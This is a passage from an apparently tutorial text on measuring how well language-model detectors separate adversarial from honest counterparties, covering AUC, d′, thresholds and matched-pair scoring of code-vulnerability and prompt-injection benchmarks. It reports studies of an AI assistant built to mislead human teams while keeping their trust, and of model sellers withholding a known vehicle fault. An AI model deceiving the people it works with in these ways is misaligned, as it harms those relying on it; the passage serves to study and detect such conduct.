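| 6 or more | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 or more | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve joins the points plotted with TPR on the vertical axis and FPR on the horizontal axis. It stays close to the diagonal when the scores carry no information, and runs up the left edge and then along the top when they are perfect.

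The area under this curve is the AUC, and it equals the probability that a random adversarial seller scores higher than a random legitimate one, with ties counting half. To see why, cut the area into five vertical strips, one for each legitimate seller. Each strip is 0.2 wide, because each legitimate seller adds 0.2 to the FPR when the threshold reaches its score. The strip's height is the TPR at that moment, which is the share of adversarial sellers with higher scores. (Where an adversarial seller has the same score, the curve slopes and the strip's average height includes half of that seller.)

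| Legitimate score | Adversarial sellers above it | Height of strip |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 of 5, and one tie | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 1 |

The average height, and therefore the AUC, is 0.86. Counting pairs gives the same answer. The adversarial seller gets the higher suspicion score in 21 of the 25 possible pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUC is 21.5/25, or 0.86.

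Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists, who were already using the area without an intuitive account of what it meant. They showed that the area equals the Wilcoxon statistic, which comes from a much older test of whether one group's values tend to be higher than another's. The two are equal whatever the distribution of the scores.

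### Adding three to every score

Now suppose someone rewrites the prompt to urge vigilance, and every score goes up by 3. The adversarial sellers score 12, 11, 11, 9 and 7, and the legitimate ones score 10, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The order within each pair hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 0.86.

But if the operator's rule is to flag any score of 5 or more, the agent now flags all ten sellers. Its TPR rises from 0.8 to 1, its FPR rises from 0.4 to 1, and J falls from 0.4 to 0.

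Unlike the detection rate, the AUC therefore doesn't reward universal suspicion, but it doesn't reveal it either. A report that gives only the AUC could describe either version of the agent, so it also needs to give the TPR and FPR at the threshold in use.

The operator can, however, tell from the AUC that the problem is easy to fix. Raising the threshold to 8 restores the old flags exactly. If the new prompt had scrambled the ranking, no threshold could have restored them.

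Real scales usually have a ceiling, so raising every score can create ties. On a scale that stops at 10, adding 3 gives the adversarial sellers 10, 10, 10, 9 and 7, and the legitimate ones 10, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The highest-scoring legitimate seller now ties with three adversarial ones, and the AUC drops to 0.80. If suspicion keeps rising until everyone scores 10, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. Software that counted ties as full wins instead of half wins would give this last detector a perfect AUC of 1, so tie handling is worth checking.

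### Scores with many ties

Hanley and McNeil's worked example has plenty of ties. One reader rated 109 CT images from patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale:

| | 1, definitely normal | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5, definitely abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 normal patients | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| 51 abnormal patients | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 |

About one in ten of the 2,958 pairs is a tie, and the AUC is 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gives 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attribute the difference to the coarse rating scale, which gives only a few points, so the straight lines between them miss some of the area under the curve.

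Suppose the reader could only say normal or abnormal, and called every 4 and 5 abnormal. The TPR would be 44/51 and the FPR 13/58, and the ROC curve would have a single point between its two ends. The AUC would fall to 0.82, although the reader's skill hadn't changed. The AUC of a yes-or-no score always equals the balanced accuracy, (1 + J)/2. So if one model answers on a scale of 0 to 100 and another answers yes or no, a higher AUC for the first doesn't by itself show that it discriminates better.

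Some tests allow a "not sure" answer. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants labeled each teammate as "AI", "human" or "not sure", and the analysis of their skill at telling the two apart left out the "not sure" answers. If a tester does the same, a detector can improve its score by answering "not sure" on hard cases. Treating "not sure" as the middle of a three-point scale keeps those cases in the AUC.

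A fine scale doesn't help if the detector uses only its two ends. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) found that radiologists' confidence scores in a study of bowel scans clustered around two values. Most of the area under the fitted curve (AUC) therefore came from parts of the curve where there were no patients, and the AUC depended on the method of fitting. A language model that answers 5 or 95 to nearly everything would cause the same problem. For such a detector, it is safer to calculate the AUC by counting pairs, and to publish the points on the curve and the share of pairs that tie.

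### d′ and the criterion

Signal detection theory can separate a detector's skill from its tendency to flag when the only data are yes-or-no flags. It assumes that the detector gives each counterparty a hidden suspicion score and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. It also assumes that the scores of adversarial and legitimate counterparties follow two bell curves with the same spread.

*d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

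d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

Here z(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies to the left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9, and spreadsheets have a function for it. The detector leans towards flagging if c is negative and towards clearing if c is positive. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to when a language model acts, counting an action it should not have taken as a false alarm.

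This is what happens to a detector with a d′ of 2 as its threshold moves:

| c | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| −2 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The AUC is 0.92 in every row. J falls from 0.68 to 0.16 with no loss of skill, which is why Stanislaw and Todorov list TPR minus FPR among the measures that mix skill with bias. A d′ of 2 is fairly high. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, people trying to tell GPT-4's answers from a human's had a d′ of 1.36 in one task and 1.10 in another. With a neutral criterion, a d′ of 1.36 corresponds to a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%.

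The purchasing agent with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 has a d′ of 1.81, which measures its skill at telling adversarial sellers from honest ones, and a c of −0.38. If it also flags a random half of the sellers it would have cleared, its TPR rises to 0.95 and its FPR to 0.65, while d′ drops to 1.26 and c to −1.02. Lowering its threshold until the FPR reached the same 0.65 would have raised the TPR to 0.99 and left d′ at 1.81.

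Knowing whether a classifier has become more willing to flag or worse at telling adversaries from honest counterparties can also help an operator decide what to fix. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that the way a judge defines reasonable doubt affects how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that language models checking other systems' recommendations will reject more correct work when the record of steps taken is longer, without necessarily getting worse at telling correct work from faulty work. If that's right, using a better model may not reduce these rejections.

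### When the two bell curves have different widths

The equal-spread assumption matters more than it may seem to. In PhishNChips, the security-first prompt raised TPR from 0.57 to 0.93 and FPR from 0.23 to 0.57, and J hardly moved. But d′ goes from 0.92 to 1.30, which looks like a real gain in skill. (These rates are averages over 11 models, so the d′ values are only illustrative.)

The gain disappears if the suspicion scores of legitimate emails are 1.42 times as spread out as those of phishing emails. Let s be the standard deviation of the legitimate scores divided by that of the phishing scores. On a graph of z(TPR) against z(FPR), the ROC curve is a straight line with slope s. The line through the two prompts has a slope of 1.42, so if s is also 1.42, both prompts lie on one ROC curve and the cautious wording only lowered the threshold.

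Two yes-or-no results can't settle which account is true. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that only graded ratings can test the assumption, because each rating level acts as another threshold and adds a point to the line. If the points fall on a line whose slope is clearly different from 1, a better measure than d′ is

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(TPR) − s × z(FPR)]

which reduces to d′ when s is 1. With s at 1.42 both prompts have a d_a of 1.00. (*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applies this model to language models, prints the formula with s multiplying the TPR term instead. That doesn't fit its own definition of s.)

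When real suspicion scores are available, the AUC avoids the problem because it needs no assumption about the curves. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used it in their reanalysis of the fake-news games and measured general suspicion with a separate index.

### Rates of exactly 0 or 1

A detector that catches all 50 frauds in a test has a TPR of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual fix is the *log-linear rule*, which adds 0.5 to each of the four counts and so gives a TPR of 50.5/51, or 0.990. Another common rule replaces only the extreme rates, changing 0 to 1/(2N) and 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases behind the rate.

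Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated the log-linear and 1/(2N) rules and found that the log-linear rule usually distorted d′ less. Neither works well for a detector that flags nearly everyone. With a true d′ of 1, an FPR of 0.95 and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ of only 0.56. The true TPR in that case is about 0.996, so in most runs the simulated detector catches every signal and the correction determines the estimated TPR.

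The log-linear rule always underestimated d′ in Hautus's simulations, but it can overestimate d′ when a test has far more adversarial counterparties than legitimate ones. Suppose a detector flags everyone in a test with 200 adversarial and 20 legitimate counterparties. The corrected TPR is 200.5/201 and the corrected FPR is 20.5/21, which gives a d′ of 0.83 even though the detector has no skill. Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers set d′ to 0 when both rates are 1, and a test for universal suspicion should do the same. Using groups of equal size also avoids the problem.

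### When only a low false-positive rate is acceptable

The AUC averages the detection rate over every possible FPR, including rates at which no operator would run the detector. It can therefore hide large differences between detectors at the rates operators would use. For example, detectors C and D both have bell-shaped score distributions and an AUC of 0.90. C's adversarial and legitimate scores are equally spread out, but D's adversarial scores are twice as spread out as its legitimate ones, so D gives some frauds very high scores and others very low ones.

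| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 30% | 61% |
| Average TPR for FPRs from 0 to 10% | 53% | 71% |
| TPR at an FPR of 50% | 97% | 92% |
| Precision when TPR is 50%, at a 1% base rate | 13% | 71% |

D is the better choice for an operator who can tolerate wrongly flagging one honest seller in a hundred, because at that rate it catches twice as many frauds as C. If a missed fraud would be ruinous and the operator can accept an FPR above about 22%, C is better.

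*TPR at a fixed FPR* is the best figure when the operator has a firm limit on false flags. Liu used it to compare PIGuard's performance on two sets of attacks, at an FPR of 1%. However, a few honest cases can decide the result. In the example with ten sellers, the TPR at an FPR of zero is 0.6. If the honest seller who scored 7 had scored 9, matching the highest fraud score, that TPR would be 0, whereas the AUC would only drop to 0.76. Measuring TPR at an FPR of 1% requires at least 100 legitimate cases, and with exactly 100, the second-highest legitimate score sets the threshold.

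The *partial AUC* is the area under part of the ROC curve, for example from an FPR of 0 to 10%. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the average TPR in the table's third row. It suits an operator who knows only roughly how many false flags are tolerable, and it varies less than the TPR at a single point. Reports need to state the range and whether they have divided by the width, since the undivided partial AUC for D is 0.07, which could be mistaken for a very poor score.

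A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against TPR as the threshold moves, which suits a reviewer working through a queue of flagged sellers. The curve is only useful if the test has the same share of frauds as real use, or if the tester recalculates precision for that share. If the scores carry no information, the curve is, on average, flat at the base rate. A useless detector would therefore have an area under the curve of about 0.9 on a test where 90% of the cases are adversarial, so the base rate belongs in the report beside the area.

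Hanley and McNeil stress that the AUC leaves out base rates and the costs of errors, because they want to measure discrimination separately from the choice of threshold. This makes the AUC useful for comparing models early on, before anyone knows how an operator will deploy them, but it is not enough on its own for choosing a detector to use on real sellers.

### A threshold picked on the test cases

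In the table of thresholds for the ten sellers, J is highest, at 0.6, for "8 or more" and "6 or more". Reporting 0.6 as the detector's J would be misleading, because the tester would have chosen the threshold by looking at the answers, and even meaningless scores have a best threshold.

If a detector's scores are meaningless and there are no ties, all 252 possible orders of five frauds and five honest sellers are equally likely. In 45 of them, or 18%, some threshold has a J of at least 0.6. The best J averages 0.31, even though the detector's true J is zero. With 50 sellers of each kind, the average is still 0.12.

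The threshold should therefore come from cases outside the test set. Srivastava and Paul set theirs on separate clean traffic. Similarly, a tester who wants an FPR of 5% can set the threshold at the score that 5% of a separate set of legitimate parties reach, then report the TPR and FPR on the test set. That FPR will probably not be exactly 5%, and readers should know the difference. The AUC avoids this problem because it requires no threshold, but a tester who tries twenty prompts on the test set and reports only the highest AUC reintroduces it.

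### A manipulative assistant in 25 teams

Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, built a suspicion score by counting. Their data come from 25 teams of three people and an AI assistant, each of which played 25 rounds of a trivia game. The assistant was helpful for the first ten rounds, then tried to mislead the team while keeping its trust for the last fifteen. Across all teams, it attacked in 260 of those 375 later rounds. A language model then classified the assistant as malicious or not, based on the players' chat, everyone's answers and how much weight each player gave the others.

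When shown ten rounds, OpenAI's o3 was right 82.0% of the time and GPT-4.1 81.2%, on a set with equal numbers of helpful and malicious stretches. When shown a single round, none of the untuned models flagged anything, so their true positive and false positive rates were both zero.

Musaffar and colleagues report a "benign bias" in the models, which they compare to sycophancy. This bias is the opposite of universal suspicion but has the same Youden's J. The models may still have found attacks more suspicious than honest rounds, but not suspicious enough to answer "malicious". The probabilities of the answer tokens could have shown this, but the study reports only the final labels.

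The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 50 single rounds, half of them attacks, and tested it on the 22 teams that had not supplied those rounds. Its recall was 100%. The results table lists its FPR as 0.178, which is almost certainly a fraction (17.8%) and not a percentage, although the recall beside it is given as 100.0. The dataset has only 365 rounds without an attack, so on a single pass even one false flag would give an FPR of at least 0.27%. An FPR of 0.178% would also mean that a single flagged round identified a malicious assistant almost perfectly, which it did not.

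The tuned model flagged too many honest rounds, so Musaffar and colleagues classified an assistant as malicious only after several flags. They tried every threshold from 1 to 15 flagged rounds, and accuracy was highest at three, at about 78%. (The text says the count must exceed the threshold, which would make it four.) They chose three on the same 22 teams that they used to measure accuracy, so 78% is probably a little high. They don't report the combined rule's true positive rate or false positive rate, only its accuracy.

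It is also unclear whether the models were given the correct answers. The paper says these were hidden, but the prompt in its appendix lists the correct option among the data supplied for each round. Having the correct answers would make it much easier to spot an assistant that gives wrong ones.

A running count has another drawback, which this test couldn't reveal because every assistant turned malicious after round ten. Honest assistants also accumulate false flags, since the count never goes down. If each honest round has a 17.8% chance of a flag, independently of the others, 26% of honest assistants would have at least three flags after ten rounds and 85% would after 25. The rule would eventually misclassify nearly every honest assistant that stayed long enough. Counting flags over only the last ten rounds, for example, would stop the total from growing with the length of the relationship.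 Testing a few teams whose assistant stayed helpful throughout would show how many false positives remain.

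## Scoring matched pairs of adversarial and legitimate cases

A detector can get a good J or AUC by recognising the kinds of message that fraudsters tend to send, such as urgent requests for a bank transfer. Matched pairs prevent this by pairing each adversarial case with a legitimate one that makes the same request in the same words. A tester can then look at the two verdicts together as well as separately.

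Suppose a buyer's agent is negotiating for a used van, and the seller writes, "The garage replaced the transmission in March, invoice attached. It's yours for £6,400 if you confirm by six tonight." In the honest version, the invoice lists a new transmission. In the deceptive version, it lists only a change of fluid. (The lie is not far-fetched. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), all the language models that played sellers withheld a transmission fault they knew about when it threatened their aims in the negotiation.)

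The adversarial and legitimate versions of a case differ in exactly one fact. *SameFact* (2026), a benchmark of 300 matched pairs of safe and unsafe situations for AI agents, follows the same rule, keeping the task, the earlier observations and the proposed action identical within each pair.

The agent reads each version in a separate conversation. If it saw both at once, it would know that one of them was deceptive and would only have to pick the worse one. There are four possible outcomes:

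| Outcome | Deceptive version | Honest version | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flagged | Cleared | The agent checked the invoice |
| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged | The deadline looked suspicious |
| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Having any invoice was reassuring |
| Reversed | Cleared | Flagged | A major repair looked like a bad sign |

### What blind flagging scores on pairs

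Now suppose the agent ignores the evidence and flags each version with probability *p*, deciding separately each time. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of its two verdicts:

| Outcome | Probability | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Both flagged | *p*² | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Both cleared | (1 − *p*)² | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
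| Reversed | (1 − *p*)*p* | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

A fair coin gets 25% of pairs right, while flagging everyone gets none right. But the coin also reverses 25% of pairs, flagging the legitimate case and clearing the adversarial one. Flagging at random with any probability *p* produces correct and reversed pairs at equal rates, so the difference between the two rates is always zero.

Real detectors that miss the evidence seldom guess at random. One that flags every message with a deadline always gives both versions of the van message the same verdict. Let *r* be the probability that such a detector flags a message with a given shared text, whichever version it reads. For that pair, the correct and reversed outcomes each have probability *r*(1 − *r*), so they still cancel out on average.

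The both-flagged rate does change. It is the average of *r*² over all the pairs, which equals *p*² plus the variance of *r*, where *p* is now the average of *r*. The more a blind detector's flags depend on the shared text, the further its both-flagged rate rises above *p*².

### Correct minus reversed equals J

Let C, B, N and R be the shares of pairs that are correct, both flagged, both cleared (neither flagged) and reversed. The detector flags the adversarial version in the correct pairs and the both-flagged pairs, so

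TPR = C + B

It flags the legitimate version in the both-flagged pairs and the reversed pairs, so

FPR = B + R

Subtracting one from the other removes B:

J = TPR − FPR = C − R

If 100 pairs contain 30 correct, 40 both flagged, 20 both cleared and 10 reversed, TPR is 0.70, FPR is 0.50 and J is 0.20. The proof holds for any detector, skilled or not, as long as it gives a verdict on both versions of every pair. (McNemar's test compares the same two counts, C and R, to see whether luck could explain the difference.)

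### What the pairs add to J

If J comes out the same, it may seem pointless to keep track of which case belongs with which. But these two detectors have the same TPR and FPR and would look identical in an unpaired report:

| Detector | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| F | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

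E gives both versions the same verdict in 80% of pairs, so its flags depend mostly on what the versions share. F's two verdicts on each pair are independent. If F's verdicts also vary from run to run, taking the majority of several runs would probably raise its J, whereas running E again would produce the same answers. E's developer should find out which topics or phrases trigger the flags.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) provides a real example of E's pattern. It tested the language model Minerva-7B on 124 pairs of risky and harmless requests. If a refusal counts as a flag, the model cleared both requests in 59 pairs and flagged both in 43. In the other 22, it flagged only the risky request. It never flagged only the harmless one. Its J was 0.18. A blind detector with the same flag rate and independent verdicts would have flagged only the harmless request in about a quarter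 of the pairs.

Pairing also keeps differences in topic and style from affecting J, because a detector that reacts only to topic or style flags both versions or neither.

### PrimeVul and the repaired functions

The fullest evidence on scoring matched pairs comes from studies of computer code. Nothing on the same scale seems to exist for counterparties. In each pair, the case to flag is a function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) with a security flaw, and the legitimate case is the same function after a programmer has repaired it. The scoring works the same way for counterparties, but a security flaw isn't an attempt to deceive, so the detection rates in these studies are weak evidence of how well a classifier would detect adversarial counterparties.

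The benchmark PrimeVul, which Ding, Fu and colleagues presented in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), defined the four outcomes. Smaller sets of pairs already existed, but PrimeVul has 5,480, and the two functions in each share at least 80% of their text. Its test set has 564 pairs, on which GPT-4 scored as follows:

| | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | J |
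|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with two examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 reasoning step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 0.05 |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% | −0.02 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did no better than guessing. It scored far below guessing on pair correctness but very slightly above it on J. Step-by-step reasoning more than doubled pair correctness, but reversed pairs rose almost as much, so J increased by only about 0.01.

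Ding and colleagues also tried to improve a smaller model, UniXcoder, by penalising missed flaws more heavily during training. F1 on the full test set rose slightly, but the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions rose from 12% to between 18% and 26%, depending on the penalty. When they capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, the model still missed around 90% of the flaws, whatever the penalty.

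### Sixty-eight models on the same pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 language models on 1,000 pairs drawn from PrimeVul and two other sources. They asked for a verdict on the first line of each answer and took the majority of three answers per function. These are the results for the seven models that they reached through an online service:

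| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | J | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.158 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.126 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.095 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.092 | 0.672 |
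| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.068 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.026 | 0.608 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven, at 0.672. It flagged 93% of the flawed functions, but also 84% of the repaired ones. Flagging every function would have given an F1 of 0.667.

The seven models also classified five published sets of pairs. Over all 42 combinations of model and set, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the both-flagged rate and only 0.16 with pair correctness. This is partly arithmetic, because when J is close to zero, F1 on a balanced test depends almost entirely on the flag rate, as it does for random flagging. If the models had been much better at the task, F1 would have reflected their skill more.

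Cichoń and Dmitruk describe the same pattern in earlier studies. In one by Du and colleagues, the rule that calls every function vulnerable had the best F1 in the table, even though it gets no pairs right.

For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval for J included zero. Their flag rates ranged from 3% to 100%. Gemma 3 12B, for example, flagged both functions in 80.8% of pairs and cleared both in 12.2%. The remaining pairs split evenly between correct and reversed, for a J of zero. The model was consistent about which functions it flagged, but it was no more likely to flag the flawed version than the fixed one.

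Most of the models behaved like this to some degree. The both-flagged rate was never below *p*² and exceeded it by a median of 0.055. (The both-cleared rate exceeded (1 − *p*)² by the same amount, as it must for any set of complete pairs.) For 64 of the 68 models, a statistical test rejected independence between the verdicts in a pair, and three of the other four flagged almost everything. Cichoń and Dmitruk say that the text common to both functions determines the verdicts. That slightly overstates the effect for the 30 models with a J clearly above zero, but it describes the rest well.

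Training a model for security work didn't help. Seven models with such training had a J between −0.03 and 0.04. One of them, OpenVul-Qwen3-4B-GRPO, is a version of Qwen3-4B, judging by its name, so the two allow a comparison that was missing for Mistral Fraud. Qwen3-4B had a flag rate of 40%, an F1 of 0.50 and a J of 0.10. The security version had a flag rate of 96%, an F1 of 0.67 and a J of 0.03. Cichoń and Dmitruk used the same prompt for every model, so the security version may do better with the prompt format it was trained on.

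A model's tendency to flag both cases can also change with the task. *GuardianBench* (2026) contains 1,512 pairs of safe and unsafe instructions to a robot in the same scene. GPT-5.2 approved both instructions in 81.2% of those pairs, nearly the same as the share of code pairs in which it flagged both. It got 15.7% of the robot pairs right and reversed 2.1%, for a J of 0.14. So an operator can't assume that a model that is too suspicious of code will also be too suspicious of sellers.

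Missing verdicts need a rule too. With answers capped at 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 ran out of room before giving a verdict in 19.3% of its answers. Software that counted these as "not flagged" would have lowered both its TPR and its FPR for no good reason. At 32,768 tokens, no verdicts were missing. (Having judge models read the answers, instead of software that looks for the verdict line, made little difference for most models.)

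### Why pair correctness can reward noise

Strict pair correctness, the share C, is usually the main result reported. A detector that flags everyone scores zero, which makes C much safer than a detection rate, but a detector can raise its score by answering more randomly. Detector F gets 36% of pairs right and E only 20%, though neither is better at telling honest from deceptive messages.

Among the 68 models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B got 20.2% of pairs right, more than Claude Opus 4.8's 17.7%. But it also reversed 21.0% of pairs, compared with 1.9% for Opus, and its J of −0.008 was close to chance.

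Counting only correct pairs can also overstate progress. Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, trained a detector on pairs of flawed and repaired functions from the Linux kernel. It got 32.6% of the test pairs right, compared with 20.6% for DELTA, the best earlier method they reproduced. But it also reversed 12.0% of the pairs, twice DELTA's 6.0%. J still improved, from 0.15 to 0.21, but by only half as much as the share of correct pairs.

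In another comparison from the same paper, adding a training step that pushes unlike functions apart raised pair correctness from 23.8% to 27.1%. J, which on a balanced test is twice the accuracy, minus one, fell from 0.146 to 0.141. That drop amounts to only about two pairs, but because J did not rise, there is no sign that the extra correct pairs came from better discrimination.

### Ranking within pairs and the mean score gap

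Suspicion scores can also reveal differences within a pair that a shared threshold hides. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) computes a language model's score as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of answering "UNSAFE" to its probability of answering "SAFE", and counts any score above zero as a flag. When both cases in a pair are flagged, the scores still show which case the model scored as riskier.

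*Ranking within pairs* is the share of pairs in which the adversarial version has the higher score, with ties counting half. The *mean score gap* is the average of the adversarial score minus the legitimate one. In this example, scores run from 0 to 100 and the agent flags anything above 50:

| Item for sale | Deceptive version | Honest version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat to rent | 92 | 88 | Both flagged |
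| Used van | 70 | 61 | Both flagged |
| Catering | 55 | 40 | Correct |
| Office chairs | 35 | 20 | Both cleared |
| Web hosting | 12 | 9 | Both cleared |

The deceptive version scores higher in all five pairs, by an average of 9.2 points, so ranking accuracy within pairs is 1. But pair correctness and J are both 0.2, and no other threshold gives a higher J. The AUC, which compares every deceptive message with every honest one, is 0.60.

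The scores depend more on what is for sale than on whether the seller is lying. Setting a separate threshold for each type of goods might solve this. However, an agent in use meets one seller at a time and has no matched honest seller for comparison, so the perfect ranking shows what information the scores contain but doesn't measure how well the agent would do in a market.

With yes-or-no flags, the mean score gap and the ranking accuracy within pairs add no information beyond J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If a flag counts as 1 and a clearance as 0, the gap is 1 for a correct pair, −1 for a reversed pair and 0 for a tied pair. The mean gap is therefore the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs, C − R, which equals J. Ranking accuracy is C plus half the share of tied pairs, which equals (1 + J)/2, the balanced accuracy.

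With graded scores, the mean gap depends on how widely the detector spreads them. Dividing every score in the table by ten would cut the gap from 9.2 to 0.92 without changing the ranking. In the PatchCon tests, UniXcoder flagged both functions in 99.5% of pairs, with a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. Its mean gap was 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could mean it failed to distinguish the functions within pairs or ranked many pairs correctly by tiny margins. Reporting the ranking with the gap would show which of these happened.

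Matched pairs can also be used to train a detector. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) pairs web pages that contain a prompt injection with the same pages without it, which tests something closer to counterparties than code does. When simply asked to identify the injected pages, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged roughly 19–28% of the harmless ones. The project therefore trained small detectors both to classify each page and to score the injected version higher than the clean one.

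### Information that never reached the verdict

Cichoń and Dmitruk used ranking within pairs to find out why the written verdicts were so poor, since a model might rank most pairs correctly but have its threshold in the wrong place. They asked six open models whether a function had a flaw and measured how probable "yes" was relative to "no". They also trained a *probe* on labelled functions from other software projects. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text.

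| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Written verdict, ties counting half | 50–57% |
| Probability of "yes" | 45–55% |
| Probe on the activations | 81–82% |

The "yes" probabilities were no better than chance, so moving the threshold wouldn't have helped. But the activations contained information related to the label that the verdict didn't reflect.

Some of the probe's accuracy came from differences in length. Repairs usually add a check, so the repaired function is longer in 87.5% of pairs, and always picking the shorter function as the flawed one would beat the probe. On 564 pairs of nearly equal length, the probe ranked a median of 78% correctly across 67 models, against 64% for a classifier based on word counts. On the 125 pairs where the repair had removed code, the median fell to 55%. The probe had apparently learned to recognise added code more than safety. Cichoń and Dmitruk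 didn't test whether the models use the information the probe found.

Pairs of sellers' messages can easily have the same defect, because the simplest way to write a deceptive version is to delete a disclosure from an honest one, which nearly always makes the deceptive message shorter. A test author should write some pairs in which the deceptive version is longer, for example because it adds an invented repair history, and check the lengths with a sign test like Xu's.

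### Why a pair test can't predict everyday false positives

Some pairs are undecidable. For example, if the buyer's agent can't open the invoice, the two versions of the van message are identical, and no detector can have an expected J above zero. Ding and colleagues warn of a similar problem with code, where a function's safety may depend on checks elsewhere in the program. A repaired function may also have another flaw that nobody has found, and then flagging both versions would be right. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't measure how well people do on their pairs, so nobody knows how much room for improvement there is.

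More evidence seems to help. In *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), cooperating agents that could consult the rest of the program got 122 of 435 PrimeVul pairs right, compared with 96 for the best earlier method. Random guessing would get about 109 right on average and reverse about as many, so the number of reversed pairs matters even for this result. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite another system that reached 64% on the same pairs by first writing out how the code should behave. Low scores on pairs may therefore reflect what the tester showed the model as much as the model itself.

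Even a fair set of pairs is much harder than ordinary traffic, because every legitimate case in it closely resembles an adversarial one. For example, Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on the PrimeVul benchmark, and the model flagged 9.4% of the repaired functions in the pairs. On the full test set, which includes 25,216 harmless functions of all kinds, its accuracy and F1 imply a false positive rate of about 0.6%.

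Its J was 0.01 on the pairs and, by the same calculation, about 0.12 on the full set. Most of its modest skill must have come from recognising the kinds of function that tend to have flaws. That skill is useful in practice, and new sellers who want a bank transfer may likewise be frauds more often than other sellers. Scoring by pairs gives no credit for recognising such patterns, and it reveals the harm to honest new sellers who also want a bank transfer.

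Rates from pairs are therefore a poor guide to how many flags will be right in use. In PrimeVul's full test set, 2.7% of the functions have a flaw. At that base rate, the true and false positive rates from the pairs imply that 3% of StarCoder2's flags would be right, but about 34% were.

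## Intervals and comparisons on small benchmarks

Suppose a benchmark has 40 adversarial and 40 legitimate counterparties, and a detector flags 36 of the adversarial ones and 6 of the legitimate ones. Its TPR is 0.90, its FPR is 0.15 and its J is 0.75. Another 80 cases of the same kind would give somewhat different figures, so a report needs to show how far off the estimates might be.

The usual measure of uncertainty is a *95% confidence interval*, a range from a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repetitions of the test. It accounts only for chance in which cases ended up in the benchmark, not for unrepresentative cases or mistakes by a judge model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

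### The textbook interval and Wilson's

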